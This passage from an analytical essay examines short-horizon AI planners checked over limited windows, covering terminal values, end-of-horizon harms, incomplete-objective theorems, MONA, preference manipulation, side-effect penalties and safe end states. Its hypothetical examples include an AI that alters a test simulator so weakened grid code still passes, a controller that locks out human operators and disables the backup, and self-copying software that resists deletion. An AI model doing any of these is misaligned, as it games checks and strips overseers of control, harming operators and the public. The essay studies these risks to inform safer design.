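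The planner looks after the stock until the final harvest because a growing stock raises its score. A later deadline postpones the collapse but does not prevent it. With ten periods, the planner would harvest about 259 units at the end and again leave nothing. If the specification forbids shortages, a check that ends with the harvest finds no violation, because the shortage begins in the next period. This harm is predictable but incidental, since the planner would do the same without a check.

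### Shadow prices and terminal values

Economists describe such problems with a *shadow price*, the amount by which the planner's total score would rise if it had one more unit of stock at a given moment. In the example, the shadow price is 1.21 at the start, 1.1 after one period, 1 just before the final harvest, and 0 for any unit left afterwards.

The zero at the end is a general result in optimal control, the mathematics of choosing actions over time. Woodward (2024), in *End points and transversality conditions*, explains it for a planner that maximises the total of F(t, x, z) from time 0 to T. Here, x is the stock, z is the planner's action, and the stock changes at a rate f(t, x, z). At each moment, the best action maximises

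H = F + λf

where λ is the shadow price. The University of Oslo's *Essentials of optimal control theory in ECON 4140* (2019) describes λ as a weight on growth, with the immediate payoff having a weight of 1. When λ is large, the planner invests in the stock. When it is close to zero, only the immediate payoff matters.

If the final stock can take any value, the planner in effect chooses it. At the best choice, a slightly larger or smaller final stock cannot improve the total, so the shadow price λ must be zero at T. Stocks of fish or water can't fall below zero, so, as Woodward explains, either λ is zero at T or the stock ends at its lower limit. In the harvesting example, the stock ends at the limit, and the planner would take more if there were more to take.

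Designers can change this by adding a *terminal value* S(x), the value the planner assigns to the stock left at time T. The end condition becomes λ = S′(x), where S′(x) is the value of leaving one more unit. The planner then harvests only until leaving the next unit is worth as much as harvesting it. With S(x) = 20√x, for example, S′(x) is 10/√x, which equals 1 when x is 100, so the planner would harvest 21 units and leave 100.

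The outcome depends on the size and shape of the terminal value. A harvested unit counts for 1, so the planner would still take all 121 units if each remaining unit counted for 0.9, but would harvest nothing if each counted for 1.01. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even slightly confusing means with ends can have severe effects. In its main example, the problem arises when the reward for an intermediate step exceeds the reward for the starting state plus a small fraction of the reward for the real goal. Keeping fish in the sea is partly a means to later harvests, so giving the remaining fish a terminal value carries the same risk.

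A terminal value depends only on the state at T, so it does not lengthen the planning horizon or give the planner a control incentive over anything later. But it can make the planner act as if it had one. Suppose designers value the contracts a planner holds on day 30 by their likely profit, and plan D's later gain of 20 comes from such a contract. The planner will now pick D over B. A terminal value that counts money or influence could therefore restore much of the motive for aimed harm that the short horizon removed.

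### End-of-horizon effects in fisheries and power grids

Resource economists and energy modellers routinely deal with these effects. In *Playing games against nature*, Ermon, Conrad and colleagues (2012) calculated the best harvesting policy for Pacific halibut in one part of the Gulf of Alaska over 33 years. Their policy closes the fishery from time to time so that the stock can recover, then prescribes a large catch in the final year. They attribute this catch to the finite horizon, which gives the planner "no reason not to exhaust the resource" as long as fishing is profitable. In their model, fish cost more to catch as they become scarce, so the planner stops before catching the last one.

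Ermon and colleagues removed the effect with a *rolling horizon*. Each year, the planner works out the best policy for the next 33 years, carries out its first year, then plans again. The final year never arrives, so the planner never has a reason to empty the sea. Under worst-case conditions, discounted revenue fell by only about 3.5 percent, from $905 million to $874 million. A rolling horizon doesn't suit every problem. In the 100-unit example, waiting always looks better than harvesting now, so a planner with a rolling two-period horizon would never harvest.

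Heavy harvesting can also begin well before the end. *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) analyses a fishery with a single harvester, which removes the usual explanation for overfishing, that each boat ignores the harm it does to the others. The harvester plans over a finite number of periods and gets nothing for the fish left at the end. Danassis and colleagues prove that fishing at maximum effort in every period is optimal if the current price is always high enough relative to the highest future price. The required ratio increases with the stock's growth rate and the number of periods left, because both make waiting more valuable. The condition may be hard to meet, since the best effort was below the maximum in the cases they solved numerically.

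Schmidt (2025), in *On long-duration storage, weather uncertainty and limited foresight*, encountered the same problem in a model of a fully renewable European energy system, which stores hydrogen in underground salt caverns to cover long periods with little wind or sun. The model covers one year, and without a further rule the planner "would empty the storage greedily" by the end of it. Schmidt therefore lets the planner choose the starting level but applies a heavy penalty if the final level differs. Schmidt calls this a coarse approximation of the value of stored energy after the year ends, and warns that it may distort the planner's decisions.

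Other researchers have looked for better ways to set the terminal value. *Optimal Hour-Ahead Bidding in the Real-Time Electricity Market with Battery Storage* (2014) suggests starting with a terminal value of zero, calculating what stored energy is worth at the start of the period, using the result as the next terminal value, and repeating until the plan stops changing. In an informal trial, this stopped the battery from running down to zero at the end. *Optimal harvesting policy for biological resources with uncertain heterogeneity* (2023) found that a simple terminal value left some fish alive to spawn in simulations of a fishery.

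An operator can also check whether the terminal value matters for the decisions at hand. *How long is long enough?* (2024) solves a storage problem twice, once with the store as empty as possible at the end and once with it as full as possible. If both solutions leave the same amount in storage after the first day, for example, conditions beyond the horizon do not affect the best plan for that day. The operator can follow that day's plan and then make a new one.

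A checker can also protect a stock, but only if somebody remembers to include it in the specification. For example, the specification might require the reservoir to be at least 60 percent full at midnight. A plan that empties the reservoir would fail a 24-hour check, even if the resulting shortage would come two days later. Under the definition by Dalrymple and colleagues, this rule would also require engineers to model the reservoir properly.

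### A theorem about incomplete objectives

The harvesting planner destroys something valuable because its objective doesn't include that thing. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model of this problem. The state of the world consists of L attributes, and people want more of each. To represent limited resources, the model requires that a function C of all the attributes not exceed zero. C rises with every attribute, so once it reaches zero, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. Designers give a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot maximizes it.

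Their Theorem 1 states that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's objective ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective mentions. This would increase the robot's score, so the state could not have been final.

Ending at the floor may be tolerable if the floor is high. Theorem 2 shows that for any level of human welfare, however low, the robot's optimisation will eventually push welfare to that level or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete objective, provided that the possible states above any given level of welfare form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this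 condition. Under some technical assumptions, it is enough that the value of one more unit of an attribute, relative to the resources it uses, falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

Now treat welfare after the verified window as the omitted attribute. Let a be welfare inside the window and b welfare after it, with both starting at 0. People care about a + b, but the planner counts only a. Suppose that resources limit the two so that eᵃ + eᵇ can't exceed 2, which makes each further unit of either more expensive than the last. The planner then lowers b to its floor:

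| Floor for b | Final a | Final b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.490 | −1 | −0.51 |
| −5 | 0.690 | −5 | −4.31 |
| −10 | 0.693 | −10 | −9.31 |

When the floor drops from −5 to −10, the planner lowers later welfare by five more units to gain about 0.003. Its objective doesn't reward making the future worse, but the planner will do so for any gain, however small.

### Whether the conditions hold after the window

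A short-sighted planner by definition gives no weight to later welfare, and a check that covers only the window does not change that. The check may even increase later harm, because if a planner can no longer gain by causing harm inside the window, later welfare may be one of the few things left to sacrifice. Diminishing returns also seem realistic, since no amount of extra electricity today would make up for an unlimited loss next month.

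The assumption of a trade-off is more doubtful. In the model, reducing an omitted attribute always frees resources for the others. This is accurate for a reservoir or a fishery, where today's use reduces tomorrow's supply, but much of later welfare doesn't conflict with present gains. For example, a well-maintained turbine is cheaper to run today and less likely to fail next month. The planner also has no reason to damage things it can't use for gain, such as a hospital in another country.

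If plans' later effects were unrelated to their gains, a search for high gains would leave those effects about average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a related result for an AI that optimises a measure equal to the true value plus an error. If the error is independent of the true value and very large errors are rare enough, stronger optimisation does not make the true value worse. However, the paper notes that earlier experiments with small reward models (networks that predict human ratings) did find such a decline, and suggests that the errors in those experiments were not independent of the true value. The errors are clearly not independent for a planner that runs down stocks, because it gains by using up what would otherwise be left for later.

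Theorem 2 also needs a low floor and thorough optimisation. A controller that can do no worse than cause a day-long power cut has a fairly high floor. People can raise the floor by repairing damage after the window ends, which the model leaves out. A 30-day planner may also run out of time before it has fully optimised its objective. So the theorem describes well which way a short-sighted planner pushes, at least where present and future compete for the same resources, but it does not show that the result will be disastrous.

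Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more pessimistic about any fixed objective that scores only outcomes. They prove that, to keep a highly capable agent above a chosen safety threshold, such an objective must contain at least d/p bits of information about what its designers want. Here, p is the highest average probability with which such an agent could bring about any one outcome, and d is larger when optimising an arbitrary objective would turn out worse. If p is one in a million and d is 2, designers must supply at least two million bits.

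One of their examples is an AI that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An AI whose objective stops at the end of a window would have the same incentive if the blackout was likely to come after the window.

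The proof makes the designers' task especially hard by assuming that an agent that knows how people value one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, can infer nothing about the others. In practice, a short rule such as "leave the reservoir as full as you found it" covers a vast number of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues also find that simple or random behaviour is safe under their conditions, so the danger comes from competence. They prove that limiting an agent's optimisation by the right amount can produce better results than having no AI at all. In the four-plan example, a planner too weak to discover A or B would choose C.

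Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose stopping the robot from changing anything its objective omits. Any gain in its score is then a real gain for people, but the designers have to protect many attributes that they may be unable to list. Turner's method, *attainable utility preservation*, limits such changes indirectly by penalising an agent for changing its ability to complete a range of other tasks. In simple simulated worlds, it produced cautious behaviour even when those other tasks were random. It might also catch some later harms early, because emptying a reservoir, for example, reduces what an agent can do before anyone runs short of water.

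The other remedy is for people to update the objective at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that matter most to them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can guarantee steady improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world only slowly between updates. But people also have to see what needs correcting. A transformer that will fail in hour 30 may still be working normally in hour 24, so an operator who judges by results up to then would have no reason to change the objective.

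## How dangerous unintended later harms are, and whether a longer horizon prevents them

Defenders of short-sighted planning can accept that such a planner sometimes causes later harm and still argue that the danger is small. Unintended harm should be rarer than harm that a capable planner is trying to cause. It should also be milder, because nothing is working to make it worse or to stop people from repairing it.

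Farquhar and colleagues make a version of this argument in an appendix to the MONA paper. They first concede that short-sighted training does not rule out long exploits, even if the training works perfectly. Suppose an exploit takes five steps and the agent counts only the next two rewards. The final reward is too far away to give it a reason to start. But if the first three steps happen to bring the most short-term reward, the agent will take them anyway. The final reward is then two steps away, so the agent can pursue it on purpose.

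In their view, finding an exploit "by accident" like this is significantly less dangerous than searching for one. Strategies that look good but turn out badly are hard to find in the real world, so they think a short-sighted agent is highly unlikely to find one without planning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* notes, however, that such an agent can still stumble into exploits that pay off at once, and some of these, such as telling users what they want to hear, could do damage long after the reward.

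The argument is convincing for harms that need a precise sequence of actions, such as deceiving an auditor for a year. Many good outcomes also occur even when a plan ignores them. Carlsmith points out that a future in which the drinking water is not poisoned next year is a much broader target than one in which a company makes a billion dollars. Most plans, even careless ones, leave the water fit to drink. But a plan can empty a reservoir without deception or precision, just by using water faster than the rain replaces it.

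### Choosing from a thousand plans

Suppose 1,000 plans pass a check and 10 of them lead to a catastrophe after the window. A short-sighted planner picks the plan with the highest gain inside the window. If gains are unrelated to later harm, the planner picks a catastrophic plan 1 percent of the time. If the 10 harmful plans also gain the most, it picks one of them every time.

For cases in between, suppose each harmful plan is k times as likely as each harmless plan to have the highest gain. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10k/(10k + 990), which is about 9 percent when k is 10 and 50 percent when k is 99.

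When gain and harm are unrelated, the defenders are right that a planner that wants the catastrophe is more dangerous. It would choose the catastrophe every time, 100 times as often as a planner without that goal. But even without that goal, a controller that chooses a new plan every day, with an independent 1 percent risk each time, has a 63 percent chance of choosing at least one catastrophic plan within 100 days.

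When gain and harm are related, the risk also depends on how thoroughly the planner searches. Suppose the gains of harmless plans follow a bell curve, and those of harmful plans follow the same curve moved up by one standard deviation. Harmful plans are still only 1 percent of the total, but they make up more of the plans with high gains:

| Gain, in standard deviations above the average harmless plan | Share of plans with at least this gain that are harmful |
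|---|---|
| 2 | 7% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 5 | 53% |

The best of 1,000 plans usually gains a little over three standard deviations, and the best of a million gains nearly five. A more capable planner, which searches more plans, is therefore more likely to choose a harmful one, even though it cares no more about the harm. But if the harmful plans' curve were one standard deviation lower than the other plans' curve instead of one higher, only about one in 4,200 of the plans gaining three or more standard deviations would be harmful, and a more thorough search would make the planner safer.

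Which case applies depends on whether the things that raise the gain also cause the harm. They do when present gains and later welfare compete for the same resources, as in the model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. One of their examples is a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. All four compete for users' limited attention. When the recommender optimises only two of these, whichever two they are, overall welfare rises at first, then falls below its starting point. So a harmless trial of a weak planner is poor evidence that a stronger one will be safe.

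### Systems that withstand careless treatment

The defenders' argument also depends on the system the planner acts on. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *manipulable* if deliberate action can easily cause harm there, and *stable* if side effects are unlikely to be bad. Their example of something both manipulable and stable is a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right spots but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. Removing an agent's incentive to control something ensures safety only if that thing is stable.

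They remove the incentive by scoring each action as though the protected variable had the value it would have had by default. In a simple test, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. The long path earns 1 point. Pushing the person into the river opens the short path, which earns 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person, while an agent with the modified score takes the long path.

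If the second agent acts at random one time in ten, it sometimes pushes the person by mistake, then deliberately takes the short path because it is now open. This resembles the accidental exploit in the MONA appendix. When 11 points are subtracted for each push to measure the damage, the ordinary agent averages −1, the careful agent 1, and the error-prone one 0.9. Here, accidents lower the average score much less than deliberate harm does, as the defenders would expect.

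The second test is less reassuring. It simulates a recommender that learns which of ten topics to show to ten types of user, who become more interested in whatever they see. An ordinary recommender gradually leads predictable users to use the platform more and to develop even more predictable tastes. The modified score slows this drift in preferences but does not stop it, and it does not noticeably reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations cause some drift. Accurate ones cause more because they show each user the same topics more often, so the drift is a normal result of good recommendations rather than a rare accident.

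One bad example is enough to show that a system is unstable. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt think proving stability is much harder, and that whether a system is stable will be an empirical question and a matter of degree. They suggest stability might be reasonable to assume for systems that engineers can isolate, or that already withstand competing pressures. For later harm, the evidence would also have to cover the period after the window, when the effects of a careless plan appear.

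### Harms that last without help

How bad a later harm becomes depends partly on what keeps it going. Some harms need nothing from the planner once the window has ended, while others need continued steering:

| Later harm | Why a planner might cause it without later goals | What keeps it going |
|---|---|---|
| An empty reservoir | Water is the cheapest source of power | Nothing, until enough rain falls |
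| Polluted groundwater | Treating waste costs money | Nothing |
| Self-copying software | Extra computers help to finish a task on time | Computers on which it can run |
| Control of an institution | People might interfere with the task | Usually continued steering, because people resist |

The defenders' argument is strongest for the last row. A planner that controls a ministry has to keep officials loyal, answer legal challenges and respond to protests. If it gives no weight to anything after day 30, it has no reason to do any of this on day 31. For the other rows, the planner's loss of interest does not reduce the harm.

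Self-copying software is an especially difficult case because it can partly direct its own actions. A planner with a short horizon might launch a program to borrow computing power for a calculation due on Friday, and the program might keep resisting deletion for years. Farquhar and colleagues think that people can probably detect and fix reward hacking today before it causes a catastrophe, but they warn that this may change, especially if models become able to replicate themselves, because an agent could then spread too widely to patch.

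A planner might also seize power to achieve a goal inside the window and not give it back when the window ends. Suppose a grid controller has 30 days to keep fuel costs low and expects the human operators to override its cheapest plans. On day 3, it revokes their passwords and disables the backup controller. On day 31, it has no reason to keep control or to give it back. A shutdown timer would turn the controller off without restoring anyone's access, so nobody could run the grid.

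The damage is small if the operators can reset their passwords in an hour, but it could be lasting if the controller has also replaced the staff who knew how to run the grid. Another person or system with long-term goals might also take over the abandoned controls. The direction required for the later harm would then come from them rather than from the planner.

A time-limited check works better here because the seizure happens inside the window. A specification that forbids any change to the operators' access would reject the plan on day 3, long before the consequences become serious. A short horizon also helps, since seizing power may not be worth the time and effort for a brief task. So accidental harm from seizing power seems easier to prevent than accidental harm from pollution or spent reserves, although it could be worse if it happened.

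### What a longer horizon changes

If a planner causes harm because it ignores the future, an obvious remedy is to make it look further ahead. The MONA appendix includes a small example in which this backfires. An agent chooses between an upper and a lower path, each three steps long. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and ends with a total reward of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and ends with −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path, and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower one, would produce this result:

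| Steps counted | Upper path | Lower path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Upper |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | Lower |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | Upper |

The one-step agent is lucky. Farquhar and colleagues use the example to explain why they can't prove a general rule about horizons without strong assumptions about the environment.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, examines the same question for an AI's influence on people's preferences. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether short or long horizons were safer. The paper reconciles their views by identifying three effects that can work against each other.

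A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If a manipulation takes ten steps, a system trained with a five-step horizon cannot carry it out during training, so it can't learn that the manipulation works.

A longer horizon also gives an AI more time to benefit from influencing people. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores 100. Leaving him alone scores 10 per step. Over two steps, influencing Bob scores 0 in total and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so an AI that looks at least three steps ahead will convert him.

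Theorem 1 generalises this example. It covers predictable environments in which a person has one of two sets of preferences, and the AI can switch them from the original set to the other but never back. If the AI can earn a higher long-run average reward per step after the switch than it ever could without it, then there is some horizon long enough that every optimal policy makes the switch. The AI loses reward by switching only once but gains at every later step, so the total gain eventually exceeds any fixed loss.

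The remaining effect favours longer horizons, because they can include later losses that a short horizon leaves out. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline gets more engagement now but leaves the user disillusioned, which reduces engagement later. A recommender that looks one step ahead and replans at every step always chooses clickbait for a user who still trusts it, but with any longer horizon it chooses ordinary news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

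This remedy works fully only if the horizon keeps moving forward. If the interaction has a known last step, a recommender that maximises total engagement will show news until that step and then show clickbait, because losing the user's trust can no longer reduce later engagement.

A longer horizon can also remove one harm and introduce another. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that gives up clickbait when it looks further ahead, but learns how to make users addicted. They also construct a case in which only intermediate horizons favor influencing a person. Influence scores −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the person alone scores 1 per step. Influence has the higher total for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones. Extending the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would therefore create the problem, and extending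 it to 20 would remove it.

In the clickbait case, the long-term harm eventually lowers the recommender's own score, but many later harms never affect the score of the system that causes them. For example, a power company's planner could look 50 years ahead and still ignore pollution that affects only people in another country. Extending the horizon prevents a harm only if the objective counts it, the planner can predict it, and no benefit within the longer horizon outweighs it.

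### Two meanings of incentive

Carroll and colleagues' broader definition of an incentive includes accidental effects. They compare how a person's preferences would change under each optimal policy with how they would change if the AI did nothing. If the two differ for every optimal policy, the objective creates an incentive for influence.

They illustrate this with an objective that rewards an AI only for behaving as randomly as possible. The AI has no control incentive over anyone's preferences, because changing them can't make its behaviour more random. But if random behaviour changes people's preferences, every optimal policy will change them, so the objective counts as creating an incentive under their definition. They chose this definition partly because of the simulated recommender, whose users' tastes drifted even without a control incentive.

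Under the broad definition, a planner has an incentive to cause later harm if it picks a plan with delayed harm because a check has ruled out a more profitable one. But it has no control incentive over that harm. The control incentive is the better guide to whether a planner will work to bring about a harm or protect it from repair, but predicting whether the harm will happen requires the broader definition.

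### The cost of making a planner care

A planner with long-term goals would avoid many side effects. But such goals could also motivate later harm, which is the reason for making the planner short-sighted. If engineers penalise a grid controller for every blackout in the next ten years, it will stop overheating transformers, but it will also have a reason to prevent anyone from replacing it with a worse controller in year four.

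Carlsmith notes that developers may already be pushing AI towards concerns of this kind. When a company trains a chatbot to be harmless, it wants the chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade. Training may cover only short conversations, but developers want the chatbot to avoid causing harm long afterwards. They would also not accept an AI that completed a short task in a way that poisoned drinking water a century later.

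This doesn't show that a harmless AI must have long-term goals. A chatbot can follow a rule against helping with bombs without trying to reduce the number of explosions in the world. But rules work less well for harms nobody has anticipated, which is where concern about the future would be most useful.

Carlsmith suggests leaving concern about long-term effects to people, much as MONA leaves foresight to an overseer. A short-sighted AI could propose plans, and people could judge their long-term effects before approving them. It could even help someone make a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year, one step at a time, if that person can recognise good steps, even ones they couldn't have thought of. If the AI can fool that person, Carlsmith expects it to propose plans that look good but fail, rather than plans aimed at taking over the world.

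That is an advantage over an AI with long-term goals of its own. But a plan can achieve its stated purpose and still do damage later, as with a new industrial chemical whose harmful effects take 20 years to appear. People have to notice that danger before they approve the plan.

### Penalising lost options

Another option is to have the planner avoid causing later harm, instead of aiming for a good future. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an agent extra reward for leaving the world in a state where it could still do other tasks. For example, an agent that breaks a vase while crossing a room can no longer put flowers in it.

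Each possible future task is to reach a particular state of the world. If task i would take Nᵢ steps from the current state, it contributes γ to the power Nᵢ, where γ is between 0 and 1. Quicker tasks therefore count for more, and impossible ones count for nothing. When the agent finishes its current task, it receives an extra reward of β times the average contribution, where β sets the importance of future tasks. It also receives smaller extra rewards along the way.

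On its own, this reward recreates the dilemma. If a person is about to eat some food, doing so will make future tasks that involve the food impossible, so the agent has a reason to take the food away. Krakovna and colleagues call this an *interference incentive*. To remove this incentive, they compare the agent's results with a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. A task that would take N steps from the agent's state and N′ steps from the baseline state now contributes γ to the power of the larger of N and N′.

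Suppose γ is 0.9 and the task would be five steps away if the agent did nothing:

| Steps to the task after the agent acts | Contribution without a baseline | Contribution with a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

With the baseline, the agent loses reward for making the task harder but gains nothing for making it easier. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in an environment without randomness, no policy earns more of this extra reward than doing nothing. The agent therefore has no reason to interfere except to complete its current task. Unlike a terminal value that counts money or influence, this reward does not increase with options beyond those the agent would have had anyway.

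The proof does not cover random events. If a visitor knocks over a vase 10 percent of the time, the agent should leave the visitor alone when that is going to happen and avoid breaking the vase itself otherwise. To do this, it would need to know what the visitor was going to do. Replaying the same random events can reveal this in a simulation, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this in the real world.

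In experiments on small grids, the exact version of the method with a baseline avoided both side effects and interference wherever it was practical to run. Without a baseline, the agent took a dish of sushi away from a diner in every episode. A neural-network version could handle larger problems but was less reliable. In the largest test, it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

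Whether a penalty for side effects gives an agent a reason to prevent delayed harm depends on the baseline used. In one example, an agent opens a door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Some methods compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Even if such a method predicts the broken vase and penalises opening the door, the agent has no reason to close it afterwards, because by then the vase also breaks in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare with a world in which the agent did nothing from the start. The vase is intact in that world, so the agent has a reason to go back and close the door.

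This choice also has a drawback. If the agent's task is to save a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, it may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Designers can prevent this by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is intact. Similarly, if operators respond to the agent's work by running down their reserves, the loss counts as an effect of the agent under this baseline, which could give the agent a reason to stop them.

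Designers must also decide how heavily to penalise lost options. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on Turner's attainable utility preservation and replaces its fixed penalty weight with one that adjusts during use, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. The weight is harder to adjust for later harm if the violations appear only after many more plans have gone ahead.

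Penalties can also make an agent less useful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies AI agents that do favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. Penalising harmful favours cut the rate of harm from 43.9 to 24.1 percent in cases designed to tempt the agents. But the agents also granted fewer favours overall, 70.5 percent instead of 77.5, and the success rate of those who asked for help fell by the same amount. Automatic feedback about downstream errors seemed to help agents keep granting favours while finding safer ways to do so.

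A penalty on lost options can extend past the verified window because it doesn't require proof. A rough forecast that a reservoir will be empty next week is enough to make a planner choose differently today. But the planner still has to make that forecast. If its world model leaves out the ageing of electrical transformers, it will predict no loss even when one is about to fail.

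## When planner, checker and training process look ahead by different amounts

A planner may count outcomes over a shorter period than the check covers, or over a longer one. Suppose the check covers 30 days:

| Planning horizon | Aimed harm after day 30 | Harm delayed by the check | Incidental harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days (shorter than the window) | No | Possible | Possible |
| 30 days (equal to the window) | No | Possible | Possible |
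| 60 days (longer than the window) | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The 10-day planner carries the same risks as the 30-day one, even though the check looks 20 days further ahead than it does. Suppose all the gains from plans A, B and C in the earlier example come by day 10. The 30-day check still rejects A, whose harm comes on day 20, so the planner takes B, whose harm comes on day 40, although it gives no weight to harm on either date.

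The extra days do help if harm follows quickly from the actions that cause it. Suppose the planner stops acting on day 10 and a cautious backup takes over. If every harm the plan can cause appears within the next 20 days, the 30-day check will catch them all. The extra days therefore have to last at least as long as the slowest harm takes to appear. An overheated transformer might fail within days, but polluted groundwater can take years to reach a well.

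The 60-day planner ignores anything after day 60, so its aimed harm has to produce a benefit between day 31 and day 60. But looking further ahead may also remove some incidental harms, as it did with the recommender's clickbait.

### A window that moves with the system

These examples involve a single check at the start. Many controllers instead use *model predictive control*: they plan a short stretch, carry out the first step and plan again, like the halibut planner with its rolling horizon. Even if a checker examines every new plan, so that no moment goes unchecked, the system can pass each check until it reaches a state in which every plan fails.

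Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and is 30 metres from a wall. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, or 400/10 = 40 metres. The checker tests only whether the car will hit anything in the next second. A plan to hold a steady speed passes, because the car covers 20 metres and ends up 10 metres short of the wall. In the following second, the car would travel another 17.5 metres even under full braking, so no plan can pass.

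By the time the wall was 30 metres away, the car could no longer avoid it. Even if it had braked at once, it would have hit the wall two seconds later at 10 metres per second. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls such a state *irrecoverable*, meaning that no violation has occurred yet but every possible sequence of actions leads to one. The paper assumes that the violation always comes within some fixed number of steps, H*. Under this assumption, a perfect planner that looks far enough ahead can avoid irrecoverable states as well as violations.

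For this car, H* is four seconds, the time it takes to stop from 20 metres per second. If it has braked fully for four seconds without hitting the wall, it never will. A check that covered one second of normal driving followed by four seconds of braking would be long enough. But *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) points out that engineers generally don't know how long the horizon needs to be. For harms such as pollution or self-copying software, there may be no useful upper limit on its length.

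### Requiring a safe end state

Control engineers have a remedy that works even with a short window. They require each plan to end in a *control-invariant* set, meaning that from any state in the set, some permitted action keeps the system inside it. This gives the controller *recursive feasibility*, which means that if it can find an acceptable plan at the start, it can always find another. The guarantee assumes that the model is accurate and nothing disturbs the system.

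For the car, the rule could be that at the end of each second, the distance to the wall must be at least v²/10. With the wall 60 metres away, the car may keep its speed for a second, because that leaves exactly the 40 metres it needs to stop. It must brake over the next second, slowing to 15 metres per second and covering 17.5 metres. That leaves 22.5 metres, which is again its stopping distance. Braking always satisfies the rule, so the car never runs out of acceptable plans. A one-second check with this end condition therefore keeps the car from ever hitting the wall, at least within the model.

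*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the term *persistent safety* for this property and gives a formula that measures it. Let h(s) be a number that is positive when state s is unsafe. The value of a state is then

V(s) = min over policies of [max over future times t of h(sₜ)]

V measures the worst moment the system will go through if it acts as well as possible from now on. For the car, let h be its position relative to the wall in metres, with negative values before the wall. At 60 metres from the wall, the best the car can do is stop 20 metres short, so V is −20. At 30 metres, it would need to stop 10 metres beyond the wall, so V is +10, although h is still −30. A check on V would therefore detect the unavoidable crash at 30 metres, when a check on h would still classify the car as safe.

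Backup controllers depend on the same distinction. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with three states. In the initial state, a safe backup controller would keep the system where it is, while an untrusted controller would move it to a middle state, from which both controllers lead to disaster. A monitor that checks only whether the next state is itself a disaster will allow that move, and the backup will then take over too late. The monitor works if it allows only moves into states from which the backup can still avoid disaster. Dalrymple's proposals rely on a backup for when verification fails, so they need this condition too.

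The simplest safe end state is one where the system can rest, but requiring it may be restrictive. If every one-second plan had to end with the car stopped, the car could never exceed 5 metres per second. Larger safe sets allow more freedom but are harder to calculate, so engineers often approximate them. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) warns that an approximate set is generally not control-invariant. Engineers commonly respond by replacing the strict end condition with a heavy penalty for missing it, which lets the controller keep operating but loses the guarantee.

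How well the end condition fits the real system also matters. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2024) tested controllers on a simulated vehicle that had to stay within the boundaries of its path. With an end condition that held for every possible value of the vehicle's parameters, the controller never ran out of acceptable plans in 20 trials. Two simpler versions ran out in six and three trials, usually because the vehicle had come too close to a boundary to recover.

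For a power grid, a 24-hour certificate could also require that the backup controller could take over at midnight and keep the grid running from then on. A plan would fail this requirement if it left a transformer beyond saving or too little water for the coming days. The requirement applies whatever the planner's motives, so it covers aimed, delayed and incidental harm. This seems a much firmer basis for safety than an argument about the planner's goals.

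The rule needs a model of what happens after midnight, which brings back some of the difficulty the deadline was meant to avoid. The task is still easier than before, because engineers only have to show that one cautious policy would work from the final state, without predicting what a more capable planner will do. The method helps little when nobody can describe a safe resting state. For a car, that state can be a standstill, but an AI that has been active in the economy may leave contracts, software and unhappy customers behind when it stops.

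### Planners that search a short way and see further

A planner's search depth can be a poor guide to its horizon. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a planner that searches n steps ahead and scores each candidate plan by

rewards over the first n steps + estimated long-term value near the end of the search

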